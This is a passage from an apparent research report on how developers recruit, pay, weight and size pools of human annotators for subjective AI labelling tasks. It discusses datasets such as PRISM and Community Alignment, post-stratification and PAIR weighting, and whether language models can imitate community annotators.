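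### Disagreement within a targeted community

Recruiting members of the targeted group doesn't guarantee a clear answer. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, which some members of the targeted group now use among themselves out of affection or pride. They recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities, each of whom labelled 100 posts containing a slur against their own community: the n-word, the b-word or the f-word (here a slur for gay men).

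The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for three of the questions.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use of the word derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Should a moderation system report the post if the writer belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should it report the post if the writer is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Every figure is below 0.34, the lowest alpha within any country in CREHate. The researchers chose posts that an automatic classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic, so they weren't looking for borderline posts. But classifiers often misjudge reclaimed slurs.

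The alpha of −0.06 for the n-word may exaggerate the disagreement. If annotators would report 95% of such posts by outsiders, two labels drawn at random would differ less than 10% of the time. A few stray labels could then bring alpha down to zero even though the annotators nearly always agreed.

Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*. Another thought it was nonsense, and the two gave the post opposite labels. In interviews, annotators also described how their upbringing and personal history with a word affected their judgments.

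Chance and colleagues recruited through organisations for Black people, queer people and women in AI, and did not aim for a representative sample. Their annotators had similar jobs and education, so they might be expected to agree more than their wider communities would, which makes their low agreement more striking. This is good evidence against letting one or two members represent a community. But the study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show whether insiders' labels are better than outsiders'.

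Some posts also target more than one group. Of the 300 posts, 25 contained at least two of the three slurs. One annotator labelling the b-word was uncomfortable judging posts that also insulted groups they didn't belong to. A developer who wants the targeted community to label such posts would need annotators who belong to several groups, or a separate panel for each group.

### Probability samples, quotas and crowd platforms

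Once developers have chosen a target population, they can look for annotators in several ways.

In a probability sample, everyone in the target population has a known chance of selection. For example, researchers might pick addresses at random and send an interviewer to each. This method can reach people who are offline or would never sign up for paid surveys, although some will refuse to take part. Such surveys can be done on a large scale. For the Integrated Values Survey, which Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe in *PLURAL*, trained interviewers questioned 156,658 people face to face in 92 countries, usually at least 1,200 per country, in widely spoken languages.

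However, that survey asked about values and didn't have people label posts or chatbot replies. An interviewer can't easily sit with someone through hundreds of items. None of the annotation studies described so far used a probability sample. A cheaper compromise would be to have a probability sample label a few dozen items and check whether a pool that is easier to recruit gives similar labels.

In a quota sample, researchers decide how many people they need from each group and accept volunteers until they have enough. The sample then matches the population on the characteristics they chose, but may differ on others. For example, the women who fill a quota for women over 65 might be more comfortable with computers than most women their age.

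Samples recruited by quota can also fail to match the population. Kirk and colleagues used the census-matched samples that Prolific offers in Britain and the United States, which cover age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific matches each characteristic separately, so a sample can have the right number of women and of Asian people but too few Asian women. If a quota fills slowly, as it may for people over 65, Prolific gives the remaining places to other groups. The American sample had too many white, middle-aged people and no Asian women aged 45 to 54.

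Researchers who use a crowd platform without quotas get whoever responds first. This is quick and cheap, and may be good enough for a task on which most people agree. The pool depends heavily on who has joined the platform, however, and this matters more for subjective tasks.

### Who is missing from crowd platforms

Kirk and colleagues counted the people on Prolific in late 2023 who were fluent in English and lived in their country of birth. The table shows some of the totals.

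| Place | Eligible workers |
|---|---|
| United States | 36,205 |
| Britain | 33,678 |
| Africa (all in South Africa) | 6,584 |
| Portugal | 3,284 |
| Mexico | 1,943 |
| Chile | 416 |
| Israel | 272 |
| Rest of Asia | 32 |
| All countries | 100,585 |

Americans and Britons made up 69% of the pool. Asia has more than half the world's people, but only 32 eligible workers came from Asian countries other than Israel.

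Coverage has improved in some places since then. Prolific had no eligible workers in India or Brazil in the 2023 count, but Agarwal and colleagues later used it to recruit 68 people from India and 75 from Brazil. They were testing whether language models trained on their data reflected the values of five countries. They also recruited 33 people from Japan but couldn't find enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe, so for those two countries they relied on a language model's scores without any human check.

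Even in countries where they found evaluators, Agarwal and colleagues didn't think they could build nationally representative panels at that scale. They therefore asked evaluators which of two replies was more typical of values in their country, rather than which one they preferred. This helps if evaluators know their compatriots well, but workers on an online platform may have a poor idea of what older or rural people think.

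A shortage of workers can also make a real difference between communities hard to interpret. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers on Prolific to test whether a chatbot's reply could correct a false belief. Replies that plainly called a statement false reliably changed the beliefs of English and German speakers. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that began with approval and then disagreed indirectly had a significant effect.

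Education could explain some of this apparent cultural difference in how people respond to criticism, because the Chinese speakers were better educated than the other two groups. The researchers had tried to balance education in early experiments but found too few Chinese participants to do it on a larger scale. *Pushback in a Haystack* also notes that many workers on Prolific are experienced at evaluating AI and have a financial reason to pay attention, so they may behave differently from ordinary users.

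Online recruitment also misses people within each country, so adding more countries wouldn't solve every problem. It excludes anyone without internet access, and the design of a task can exclude many more. The PRISM study required a laptop or desktop computer, which ruled out people who go online only by phone. Instructions in English rule out people who can't read English, even if the items are in their own language.

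### PRISM

PRISM aimed to collect opinions about chatbots from a much wider range of people than earlier datasets. Its 1,500 participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They were then asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to each opening message. Participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued talking to the model they rated highest.

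The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good reply, so the ratings reflect each person's own judgment. They published each person's ratings with a detailed profile of that person. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

Kirk and colleagues tried to stop the largest national workforces from dominating the data. They set up separate studies for 33 countries or regions, divided the participant places among parts of the world, and limited each country to 100 places, apart from the special samples in Britain and the United States.

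Counting countries of birth makes the dataset look more global than it is. The participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. The United States and Britain were the birthplace of 42% of participants and home to 48%. Nineteen people were born in Nigeria and nine in India, but nobody lived in either country. Of the 50 born in the Middle East, 47 were from Israel. About 65% of all participants were white and 59% had a university degree. The researchers acknowledge these imbalances and warn against treating regions as cultures.

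The small regional samples limit what PRISM can show about differences between communities. A version of Llama ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a version of Mistral ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people produced very unstable rankings. Only 60 participants were born in Asia, so chance alone could have moved a model several places.

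Participants also chose their own topics, so people in different countries mostly rated replies to different questions. There were a few exceptions; for example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. With so little overlap, PRISM is better suited to studying how individuals differ than to comparing how countries judge the same items.

### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues collected a larger dataset called Community Alignment in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. It contains 233,319 comparisons in which an annotator chose the best of several replies. About two-thirds are in languages other than English. Annotators wrote some of the prompts, but at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 shared prompts. The dataset therefore allows more direct comparisons between annotators than PRISM does.

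The comparisons came from 3,603 annotators, who didn't match the intended population. Some groups were badly underrepresented in the first round of recruitment, so the researchers ran a second one aimed at those groups. The full dataset is still not balanced, but the researchers used an algorithm to select a subset of 2,215 people that is roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

| Country | All annotators | Balanced subset | Share of subset who had completed post-secondary education |
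|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 73% |
| France | 505 | 225 | 79% |
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 74% |
| Italy | 531 | 290 | 71% |
| United States | 672 | 350 | 77% |

Zhang and colleagues found education the hardest characteristic to balance and gave up on matching it. Most Indian adults have never been to university, so the Indian subset clearly doesn't represent the country's residents. It may be closer to the users of generative AI, who are probably better educated than average, but the researchers had hoped to match those users' education too. They warn readers not to treat the subset as fully representative.

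The researchers describe several practical obstacles:

- Many people over 55 struggled with the annotation software and needed help by video call. Their work was often late or incomplete.
- Every annotator had to know some English, even to label replies in Hindi or Portuguese. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that managers could check their work.
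- Fewer women than men took part in India, where 69% of annotators were men.
- India, France and Italy have little or no official data on ethnicity. The researchers used language or ethnolinguistic group in India, immigration status in France and nationality in Italy.

These substitutes can hide the differences a developer cares about. A French citizen born in Lyon to Algerian parents counts as a non-immigrant, just like someone whose family has lived in France for centuries.

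For a separate survey, the same project recruited nationally representative samples through the polling company YouGov. Each of the five countries had 3,000 respondents, matched on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. They answered 20 questions in a local language, although half of the Indian respondents preferred English. The annotators, by contrast, had to complete ten training tasks and write explanations in English, and the median annotator held 26 conversations. This suggests that long, demanding tasks are a large part of the recruitment problem. Shorter tasks with local-language instructions would probably let a broader range of people take part, though each person would contribute fewer labels.

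### Preferences for answers that nobody offers

Even a perfectly representative pool of annotators can choose only among the replies it sees. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that mentions their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the replies on the screen are secular, annotators who would prefer a religious one still have to choose a secular one. Their choices will make it look as if everyone wants a secular reply.

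Zhang and colleagues used the YouGov survey to test whether this happens in practice. For each of 60 everyday prompts, they prepared three replies that differed in values, plus a model's default reply. Most sets covered one of two contrasts from research on global values. One is between traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, and secular ones. The other is between "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and individual freedom.

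People within each country varied widely in which replies they chose, but when 21 leading language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their replies were on the secular and self-expression side. According to the researchers, these replies matched only 41% of people's preferences.

That figure may make the mismatch look too precise. Each respondent saw 20 prompts, about 14 of which involved these two contrasts, so a person's position on each contrast came from roughly seven choices or fewer. Someone who picked replies at random could easily have scored as quite traditional or quite secular, so the spread of scores alone can't show how much people's values differ.

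The survey also found that the five countries differed little on these contrasts, even though they are known for separating countries in surveys of values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the subjects were everyday ones. A national difference in views on religion may have little effect on which wedding toast or travel tip people prefer.

The researchers then tested the problem without human annotators, using a language model as a judge that always picked the reply closest to a given value, such as traditional values. A chatbot trained on these choices should become more traditional. The judge compared each trained model's replies with the original model's, so a score of 50% means training made no difference. The table shows the results for traditional values with one common training method and two sizes of Llama model.

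| Source of the replies | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| One model, each reply generated independently | 49% | 50% |
| 21 models, each reply generated independently (the original PRISM replies) | 56% | 53% |
| One model, asked for four replies with diverse values | 81% | 82% |

Using 21 models barely helped because they gave similar answers. Asking one model to write all four replies together and make them represent diverse values worked. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They used it to generate most of the replies in Community Alignment.

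This is strong evidence that the choice of replies can undermine an otherwise good annotator pool. The judge had a clear and consistent preference, but the model could hardly learn it in training when the replies were too similar. Deliberately varying the replies didn't always help, though. For survival values, with a simpler method that only put examples in the prompt, the smaller model scored 43% with the varied replies and 49% with the PRISM ones.

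A deeper limitation is that the range of options still depends on a language model, which may omit or caricature values that are rare in its training data. In an earlier exploratory study, about 200 people in each country could write their own reply if none of the options suited them. This is slower, but it can reveal preferences that the model's options would miss.

### What laboratories disclose about their raters

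Outsiders can judge whether a pool is suitable only if the developer describes it. Kirk and colleagues compared what five papers from 2020 to 2022 reported about the people who rated or tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The demographic figures covered between 19 and 533 people per paper. Both Anthropic papers used only raters who lived in the United States, and the DeepMind paper used only raters who lived in Britain. In one of the OpenAI papers, 22% of raters lived in the Philippines, 22% in Bangladesh and 17% in the United States.

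Meta's account of Community Alignment is much more detailed. It covers recruitment in 2025 and gives the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation by country, along with their pay, instructions and quality checks. It also explains where recruitment fell short. But these annotators worked on a public research dataset, and the people who rate Meta's commercial models may be different.

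### Pay, distressing material and privacy

Low pay can narrow a pool to people who have few better options or a lot of spare time. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour in every country, and Agarwal and colleagues paid $8. The same rate may attract students in one country and experienced professionals in another, which makes national samples harder to compare.

Higher pay alone isn't enough to make an annotator pool representative, because it doesn't help people who can't read the instructions or use the software. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and the project still missed its targets for age and education.

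The people whose judgments of hateful material matter most may also find it the most upsetting. Chance and colleagues screened out volunteers who weren't comfortable with the task, encouraged the rest to take breaks over about two weeks, and let them withdraw at any time. They paid $45 in gift cards for a completed task. Only 21 of the 54 people who signed up finished, though the researchers don't attribute all of the losses to the content.

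These precautions are right, but they probably affect the labels. People who can read a hundred posts containing a slur against them may be less troubled by the word than those who decline. A developer could reduce this bias by giving each person fewer posts and paying for partial work. In PRISM, anyone who left partway through a stage was not paid for that stage, which pressured people to continue.

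To show that a pool is representative, developers need personal information that some annotators would rather not give. In the American part of Community Alignment, 18% of annotators declined to state their ethnicity, as did 16% of those in the balanced subset. With so many answers missing, nobody can be sure how balanced the subset is.

Ethnic categories can also fit people poorly. Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity in their own words and got 264 different answers. When they asked a language model to sort these into groups, it classified people who had written "American" as white, so two researchers had to check the results by hand.

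Publishing the answers also puts participants' privacy at risk. PRISM's conversations cover subjects such as abortion, religion and disputes at work, and the dataset links them to each person's age, ethnicity, religion and country. The researchers removed names and banned attempts to identify anyone, but acknowledge that some risk remains. The risk is greatest in countries where recruitment was hardest. For example, only one participant lived in Iceland, so an acquaintance who knew that this person had taken part could find everything they wrote. In some countries, the researchers didn't try to balance men and women, because there were so few workers that doing so could have compromised their privacy.

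## How many annotators does each community need, and can weighting correct an unbalanced pool?

The number of annotators each community needs depends on what researchers want to estimate. They need about a hundred members of a community to label a post if they want to know what share of that community would call it offensive. One annotator per post can be enough to estimate how often the community calls posts offensive in general, as long as there are many posts and many annotators. Weighting can correct for having too few members of some group in the pool, but it makes the results less precise and can't correct for groups that are missing altogether.

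### Margins of error for one item

Suppose researchers draw n annotators at random from a community in which a share p would call a post offensive. The 95% margin of error on their estimate is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a community is evenly split on a label, about 95% of five-annotator panels will come within 44 percentage points of the true share (1.96 × √(0.25 / 5)). Reducing this margin to 10 points takes about 96 annotators, or 35 if 90% of the community agrees.

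Comparing two communities takes more people, because both estimates contain errors. The table assumes an even split in each community.

| Annotators per community | Margin for one community's share | Margin for the difference between two communities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 points | 62 points |
| 10 | 31 points | 44 points |
| 25 | 20 points | 28 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 96 | 10 points | 14 points |
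| 192 | 7 points | 10 points |

The formula is only approximate for small panels, but an exact calculation also gives a wide interval. If three of five Singaporean annotators call a post hateful, the 95% confidence interval for the share of Singaporeans who would do so runs from 15% to 95%. CREHate and Multi3Hate have about five annotators per country, so they provide little evidence of how any two countries differ on a particular post.

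Researchers who only want the majority label often need fewer annotators. To have a 95% chance of matching the community's majority, a panel needs about 7 people if 80% of the community agrees, 15 if 70% agrees and 65 if 60% agrees. Five annotators are nearly enough for posts with 80% agreement, but far too few for contested posts with agreement closer to 60%.

Collecting 96 labels per country on all 1,580 CREHate posts would have required about 758,000 labels instead of 39,500. At the study's rate of about £0.90 for 15 posts, annotators' pay would have been roughly £45,500 instead of £2,400. The study already had enough people, since even Singapore had 103 annotators, but each would have had to label nearly every post. A cheaper plan would be to collect five labels per country on every post and 96 on a random hundred.

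### One item or an average over many

Estimating an average over many posts requires a different design. Suppose the share of a community that labels a post "offensive" averages 50% across posts, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A researcher can afford 1,000 labels, each from a different person, and chooses the posts at random.

| Posts | Annotators per post | Margin for one evenly split post | Margin for the average over all such posts |
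|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | No useful estimate | 3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 44 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 22 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 10 points | 19 points |

Ten posts give a poor estimate of the average rating, however many people label them, because the ten may be unusually mild or nasty. With 1,000 posts, unusual posts and unusual annotators largely balance out. If two communities label the same posts, much of the variation between posts affects both averages equally, so the researcher needs fewer posts to compare the communities.

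These margins widen when the same people label many posts. Suppose the rate at which annotators say "offensive" varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 points. If ten people label 100 posts each, the margin for the average rises from 3 points to about 10. If a hundred people label ten posts each, it rises to about 4. Researchers therefore need to report how many people labelled the data as well as how many labels each item received.

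### Dividing a budget between items and annotators

Most research on this trade-off concerns a slightly different problem, how to tell which of two AI models gives answers closer to people's. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted simulations to seven datasets, including toxic comments, misogynistic tweets in Arabic and product reviews. In these simulations, model A answered just as the human annotators did, while model B's answers were off by a small random amount on each item. The researchers looked for the fewest labels a statistical test would need to detect that A was better.

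Homan and colleagues tried three sizes of error for model B. With the middle size, and with models scored by their average distance from the human ratings, 100 annotators per item worked best for six of the seven datasets and 10 for the seventh, Measuring Hate Speech. The total number of labels needed ranged from 2,000 to 100,000. When model B's error was larger, the best number per item fell to 50 for three datasets and to one for Measuring Hate Speech. They conclude that even a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 annotators per item when it uses this score.

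The figure of 100 is uncertain for two reasons. Most of the datasets have only three to six ratings per item, so the researchers had to assume how the opinions of 100 people would be distributed. Their simulation also drew as many answers per item from each model as there were annotators, so some of the benefit of adding annotators may come from averaging out randomness in the models' answers, which a developer can do without paying more people.

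Earlier evidence favoured rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per document produced more stable system rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. However, the study didn't test anything close to 100 ratings per document, and the best design also depends on how developers score the models.

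Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Forest vs Tree* with simulations based on several datasets, including the DICES chatbot safety ratings. If a model only had to match the most common label, the smallest reliable test used 1,000 labels, one per conversation. If it had to match the full spread of labels, such as 60% "safe" and 40% "unsafe", 500 labels were enough, with 80 per conversation. It makes sense that matching the spread takes more annotators per conversation, since you can't see a spread from a single label.

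Korn and Welty's (2026) blog post about the research, *Building better AI benchmarks*, advises developers that they often need more than ten raters per item and that around 1,000 labels in total can be enough. But the 1,000 labels only had to detect a fairly bad model, whose label probabilities were 30% noise. Two good models would be harder to tell apart. With 80 annotators per conversation, 500 labels also cover only about six conversations. That is enough in a simulation where model B has the same kind of fault everywhere, but a real chatbot might handle those six conversations well and fail on a subject that none of them mentions.

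These simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption. They resampled a part of DICES in which the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations. One method drew a new set of raters for each conversation, and the other used one panel for every conversation, as happens in a real study.

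When the same panel rated every conversation, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 on two measures of how well a model matches the spread of labels. A few strict raters in a fixed panel push every conversation towards "unsafe", so cancelling out their influence requires more raters rather than more conversations.

The increase was smaller when model B was closer to model A, with the best number rising only from 80 to 100. When models only had to match the most common label, the best number stayed at 40. The true optimum could be above 100, since that was the largest number the researchers tried.

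Ignoring who gave each label can also make a test seem to need fewer labels than it does. In a toxicity dataset in which the same people labelled batches of 20 comments, a test of matching the most common label seemed to need 500 labels, but it needed 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch's raters together.

None of these studies was designed to measure how communities differ. They support using many annotators per item when the spread of opinion matters, but they don't justify a quota of 40 or 100 for each country. The margin-of-error formula is a more direct way to work out how many annotators each community needs, but it assumes a random sample from the community, which hardly any annotation project has.

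### Post-stratification

Post-stratification is a standard way to adjust an unbalanced sample. Researchers divide the annotators into groups, such as men and women under and over 40, and give each person a weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the annotator pool

Weighting gives annotators from underrepresented groups a weight above 1 and annotators from overrepresented groups a weight below 1. Researchers then use the weighted labels to calculate averages or train a model.

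The shares used for weighting have to describe the population being studied. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed people who use AI and weighted them to resemble AI users instead of all adults. Because AI use rises with education and falls with age, weighting to all adults would have overrepresented older and less educated users.

Groups can't be too narrow, either. Two genders, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three levels of education make 120 combinations, so a pool of 100 people would leave at least 20 combinations empty. Researchers can merge groups or use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population totals for gender, then age, and so on, repeating until all the totals match. A raked pool, like Prolific's census-matched samples, can match the population on each characteristic separately and still have the wrong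 balance in some combinations.

### Weighting annotations with PAIR

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied post-stratification to training data. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, which means copying labels from groups with too few annotators. They imagined a population split evenly between type A, who are less likely to call a tweet offensive, and type B, who are more likely to. Each tweet had six labels from type A and three from type B. The method works like this:

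1. Type A makes up half the population but two-thirds of the pool, so its weight is 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75.
2. Type B makes up half the population but one-third of the pool, so its weight is 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5.
3. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so the researchers multiply both by 4/3, which gives 1 and 2.
4. They keep each type A label once and duplicate each type B label. The tweet now has six labels of each type.

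Duplication can change the majority label. If one of the six type A annotators and all three type B annotators call a tweet offensive, duplicating the type B labels raises the share of offensive labels from four in nine (44%) to seven in twelve (58%).

Copying is easy to understand but crude when the weights aren't whole numbers. Weights of 0.9 and 1.4 both round to 1, so nobody's labels would get an extra copy. Researchers could multiply the weights by ten and make 9 and 14 copies, or apply the weights directly during training.

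Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 English tweets. They started with 12 real labels per tweet, then generated artificial ones by lowering the share who said "offensive" for type A and raising it by the same amount for type B. This shift ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. They trained a language model on four versions of the data:

- a representative version with six labels of each type
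- a version with six type A labels and three type B labels
- a version with nine type A labels and three type B labels
- the six-and-three version after PAIR had duplicated the type B labels

They scored the models on calibration, meaning how closely a model's predicted probability matched the share of annotators who called the tweet offensive. Models trained on unbalanced data were less well calibrated, and their calibration got worse as the difference between the two types grew. The PAIR model did about as well as the one trained on representative data.

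F1, which scores only the yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed between the four versions because the imbalance changes few majority labels. Even with a shift of 30 points, a pool of six type A and three type B annotators understates the population's share by only 10 points, since the two types' shifts partly cancel out. The majority label therefore changes only for tweets that between 50% and 60% of the population would call offensive. A developer who checks only F1 could miss the effect of an unbalanced pool. The improvement in calibration is valuable if moderators review posts in order of predicted probability, but less so if the system removes everything above 50%.

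PAIR improved neither calibration nor F1 for hate speech, a label annotators had applied only 16.7% of the time. For moderate shifts, the hate speech models trained on unbalanced data were even better calibrated than the one trained on representative data.

The simulation may explain this odd result. Suppose 5% of the original annotators called a tweet hateful and the shift is 20 points. The share for type B rises to 25%, but the share for type A can only fall to zero, so a balanced pool averages 12.5%. The unbalanced pool averages 8.3%, which is closer to the original 5% that the researchers used to score the models. The unbalanced pool therefore scored better for reasons unrelated to how well it represented the population.

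When Eckman and colleagues looked only at tweets that between 40% and 60% of annotators had labeled hateful, this problem disappeared. The PAIR and representative models did about equally well, and both appeared to do better than the unbalanced ones.

The experiment is good evidence that duplication works when researchers know exactly which groups label differently, but real annotators don't come in two types with uniform habits. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used for the weights are related to the labels. Orlikowski and colleagues found that age, gender, race and education barely helped to predict how a new American annotator would label a text. Weighting an American pool by these characteristics may therefore change the labels very little, even if it makes the pool look much more representative.

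### The price of weighting

Weighting makes an estimate depend heavily on a few people. The effective sample size measures the cost, as the number of people in an unweighted random sample that would give an equally precise estimate. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, give a formula that amounts to this when every group has at least one member in the pool:

effective size = n / Σ(q² / p)

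Here n is the number of annotators, q is a group's share of the population, p is its share of the pool, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. Suppose a group makes up 18% of the population but only 2 of 100 annotators:

effective size = 100 / (0.18² / 0.02 + 0.82² / 0.98) = 100 / 2.31 = 43

Each of the two annotators has a weight of 9, and everyone else has a weight of about 0.84. The margin of error for an evenly split post is 15 points, compared with 10 for a balanced pool of 100. If one of the two changes a label, the population estimate moves by 9 points.

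Recruiting more people from the large group hardly helps. A pool of 1,000 with only two members of the small group would have an effective size of 59, and adding more people from the large group could never raise it above 62. Adding just eight people from the small group to the original pool of 100 would raise its effective size from 43 to 99. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on recruiting from the scarcest group before relying on weights.

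The formula gives the precision of an estimate for the whole population, not for the small group, whose opinion is still estimated from only two people. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting samples, explains that the formula also assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers. If the small group labels very differently from everyone else, the formula is only a rough guide.

Duplicating labels can hide the loss of precision from weighting. In the PAIR example, the adjusted data contains 12 labels per tweet, but the formula gives the nine original annotators an effective size of 8. A researcher who treated the copies as new people would report a margin of 28 points instead of 35.

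The losses can be large in practice. Hadfield and Konya examined Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI that recruits about 1,075 people in some 60 countries each time. After weighting by country, gender and age, the average effective sample size was 189. The calculation counts only respondents whom the researchers could match to a population group, and their figures imply that this was about half of them. Unequal weights then cut the effective size to about a third of the matched number. Annotation projects that try to represent the whole world with a thousand people can expect similar losses.

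### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting can't correct for a group with no annotators in the pool, because there are no labels to weight. Researchers sometimes merge the missing group with a similar one, for example by using annotators aged 50 to 64 to represent everyone over 50. That assumes the two groups would label alike, which the data can't confirm. PRISM had no participants living in India or Nigeria, so no weighting could make it represent people there. Its users can either recruit participants in those countries or limit their claims to a smaller population.

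Weighting also fails if a group's annotators label differently from its other members. Suppose 70% of the small group in the previous example would call a post offensive, but only 40% of its members who join crowd platforms would. Of people outside the group, 30% would.

| Estimate | Share who say "offensive" |
|---|---|
| True population share | 37.2% |
| Pool without weights | 30.2% |
| Pool with weights | 31.8% |

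Weighting removes less than a quarter of the error here, and in other cases it could increase the error. If only 20% of the group's platform members would call the post offensive, weighting would lower the estimate from 29.8% to 28.2%, further from the true value.

Recruiting more annotators in the same way wouldn't help. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a stricter effective sample size that counts bias as well as random error. The weighted estimate in the table is 5.4 points too low, which is typically how far off a random sample of about 80 people would be. So even a million annotators recruited this way would do no better than about 80 chosen at random, although their ordinary margin of error would be tiny.

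Researchers can't detect this from the annotator pool alone, so they would need to compare the pool with a small probability sample. Weighting by a more relevant characteristic, such as how often someone encounters slurs, might also help, but official statistics rarely include such characteristics.

Even a perfectly weighted pool gives a small group little influence. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated moderation with the judgments of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 online comments. They drew teams of 20 from this pool, and for each comment, one team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. They then calculated, for each group, how much of the toxicity it saw in the comments had been removed.

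Moderation helped lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users less than other users in all four kinds of pool tested, including one that matched the American population. It removed 9–11% of the toxicity that LGB users perceived, compared with 14–18% for everyone else. The gap closed only when LGB people made up about 40% of the pool. Black users saw the smallest reduction in perceived toxicity of any racial group, at 11–14%.

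The simulation may exaggerate how much people benefit from moderators of their own group. Only a handful of people rated each comment, so the person who removed it could also have supplied much of the group's toxicity score.

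## Can language models stand in for annotators from a community?

Weighting can't help with a community that has no annotators in the pool, so some researchers have tried using a language model instead. The simplest method is to prompt the model to answer as "an annotator from India". Developers can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on data from a country, or have it label everything and then correct the results using a small sample of human labels. Prompting has mostly failed. Fine-tuning and correction work better, but both depend on data from real people in the community.

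### Early tests on hate speech

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on CREHate. Its answers matched the American majority label on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean majority label on 74.7%, with the other three countries in between. For comparison, two random five-person panels agreed with each other on about 81% of posts, and the South African panel agreed with the Singaporean panel on 74.0%. GPT-4 therefore matched the Singaporean labels about as often as the South African panel did.

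Noise in Singapore's labels doesn't fully explain the gap. On posts where all of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4 matched 95% of the American labels but only 87% of the Singaporean ones.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether each post was hateful "in Singapore", "in Australia" and so on. Naming a country changed 6.5–8% of the answers but didn't improve the match with that country's labels for any of the five countries. For Singapore, the match fell to 73.3%.

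Bui and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Multi3Hate memes. They tested five models that can process images on memes in five languages, presenting the caption in two ways. In 42 of the 50 combinations, the model's labels matched American labels best. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on the English memes.

| | US | Germany | Mexico | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's match with the majority label | 75.8% | 72.2% | 69.2% | 63.1% | 68.7% |
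| Match from calling every meme hateful | 51% | 59% | 55% | 60% | 63% |

Labelling every meme hateful would have matched the Indian majority labels almost as well as GPT-4o did. Giving GPT-4o the Hindi memes raised its agreement with Indian labels only to 65.4%, slightly below the American panel's 67%. Writing the prompt in the annotators' own language made no significant difference when the language matched the country. Naming the country lowered GPT-4o's agreement with Indian labels by 2.7 points and with German labels by 2.0, though drops this small could be due to chance.

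### Identity prompts in newer models

Those models are long out of date, but identity prompts remain unreliable. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on American ratings of politeness and offensiveness. Telling a model to adopt a demographic persona gave more variable results than the other kinds of prompt tested, and often the worst results.

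An identity prompt can also improve accuracy for the wrong reason. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found that models generally rated posts as more hateful than human annotators did. A right-wing persona made two of the models much more accurate than a left-wing one did. The right-wing persona may have helped by making them flag fewer posts, which would partly offset their over-flagging even if the original annotators weren't right-wing.

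Researchers disagree on whether a model should change its labels when it is given an annotator's identity. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) gave 17 models different identities, such as "Female" or "Male", and treated any resulting change in a hate speech label as bias. A model with a perfect score on this test would label each item the same way under every identity, so it would be useless for simulating how communities differ.

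Using a model developed in the community's own country isn't a reliable fix either. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models with the populations of three countries, and none fitted the population of its own country best.

Some evidence suggests that models don't favour particular groups much. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared three models' labels with individual annotators' labels in four datasets of toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. Agreement between models and annotators depended far more on how much the annotators disagreed with one another than on their gender, race or education. The models' labels matched those of white annotators more closely in some datasets and those of non-white annotators more closely in another.

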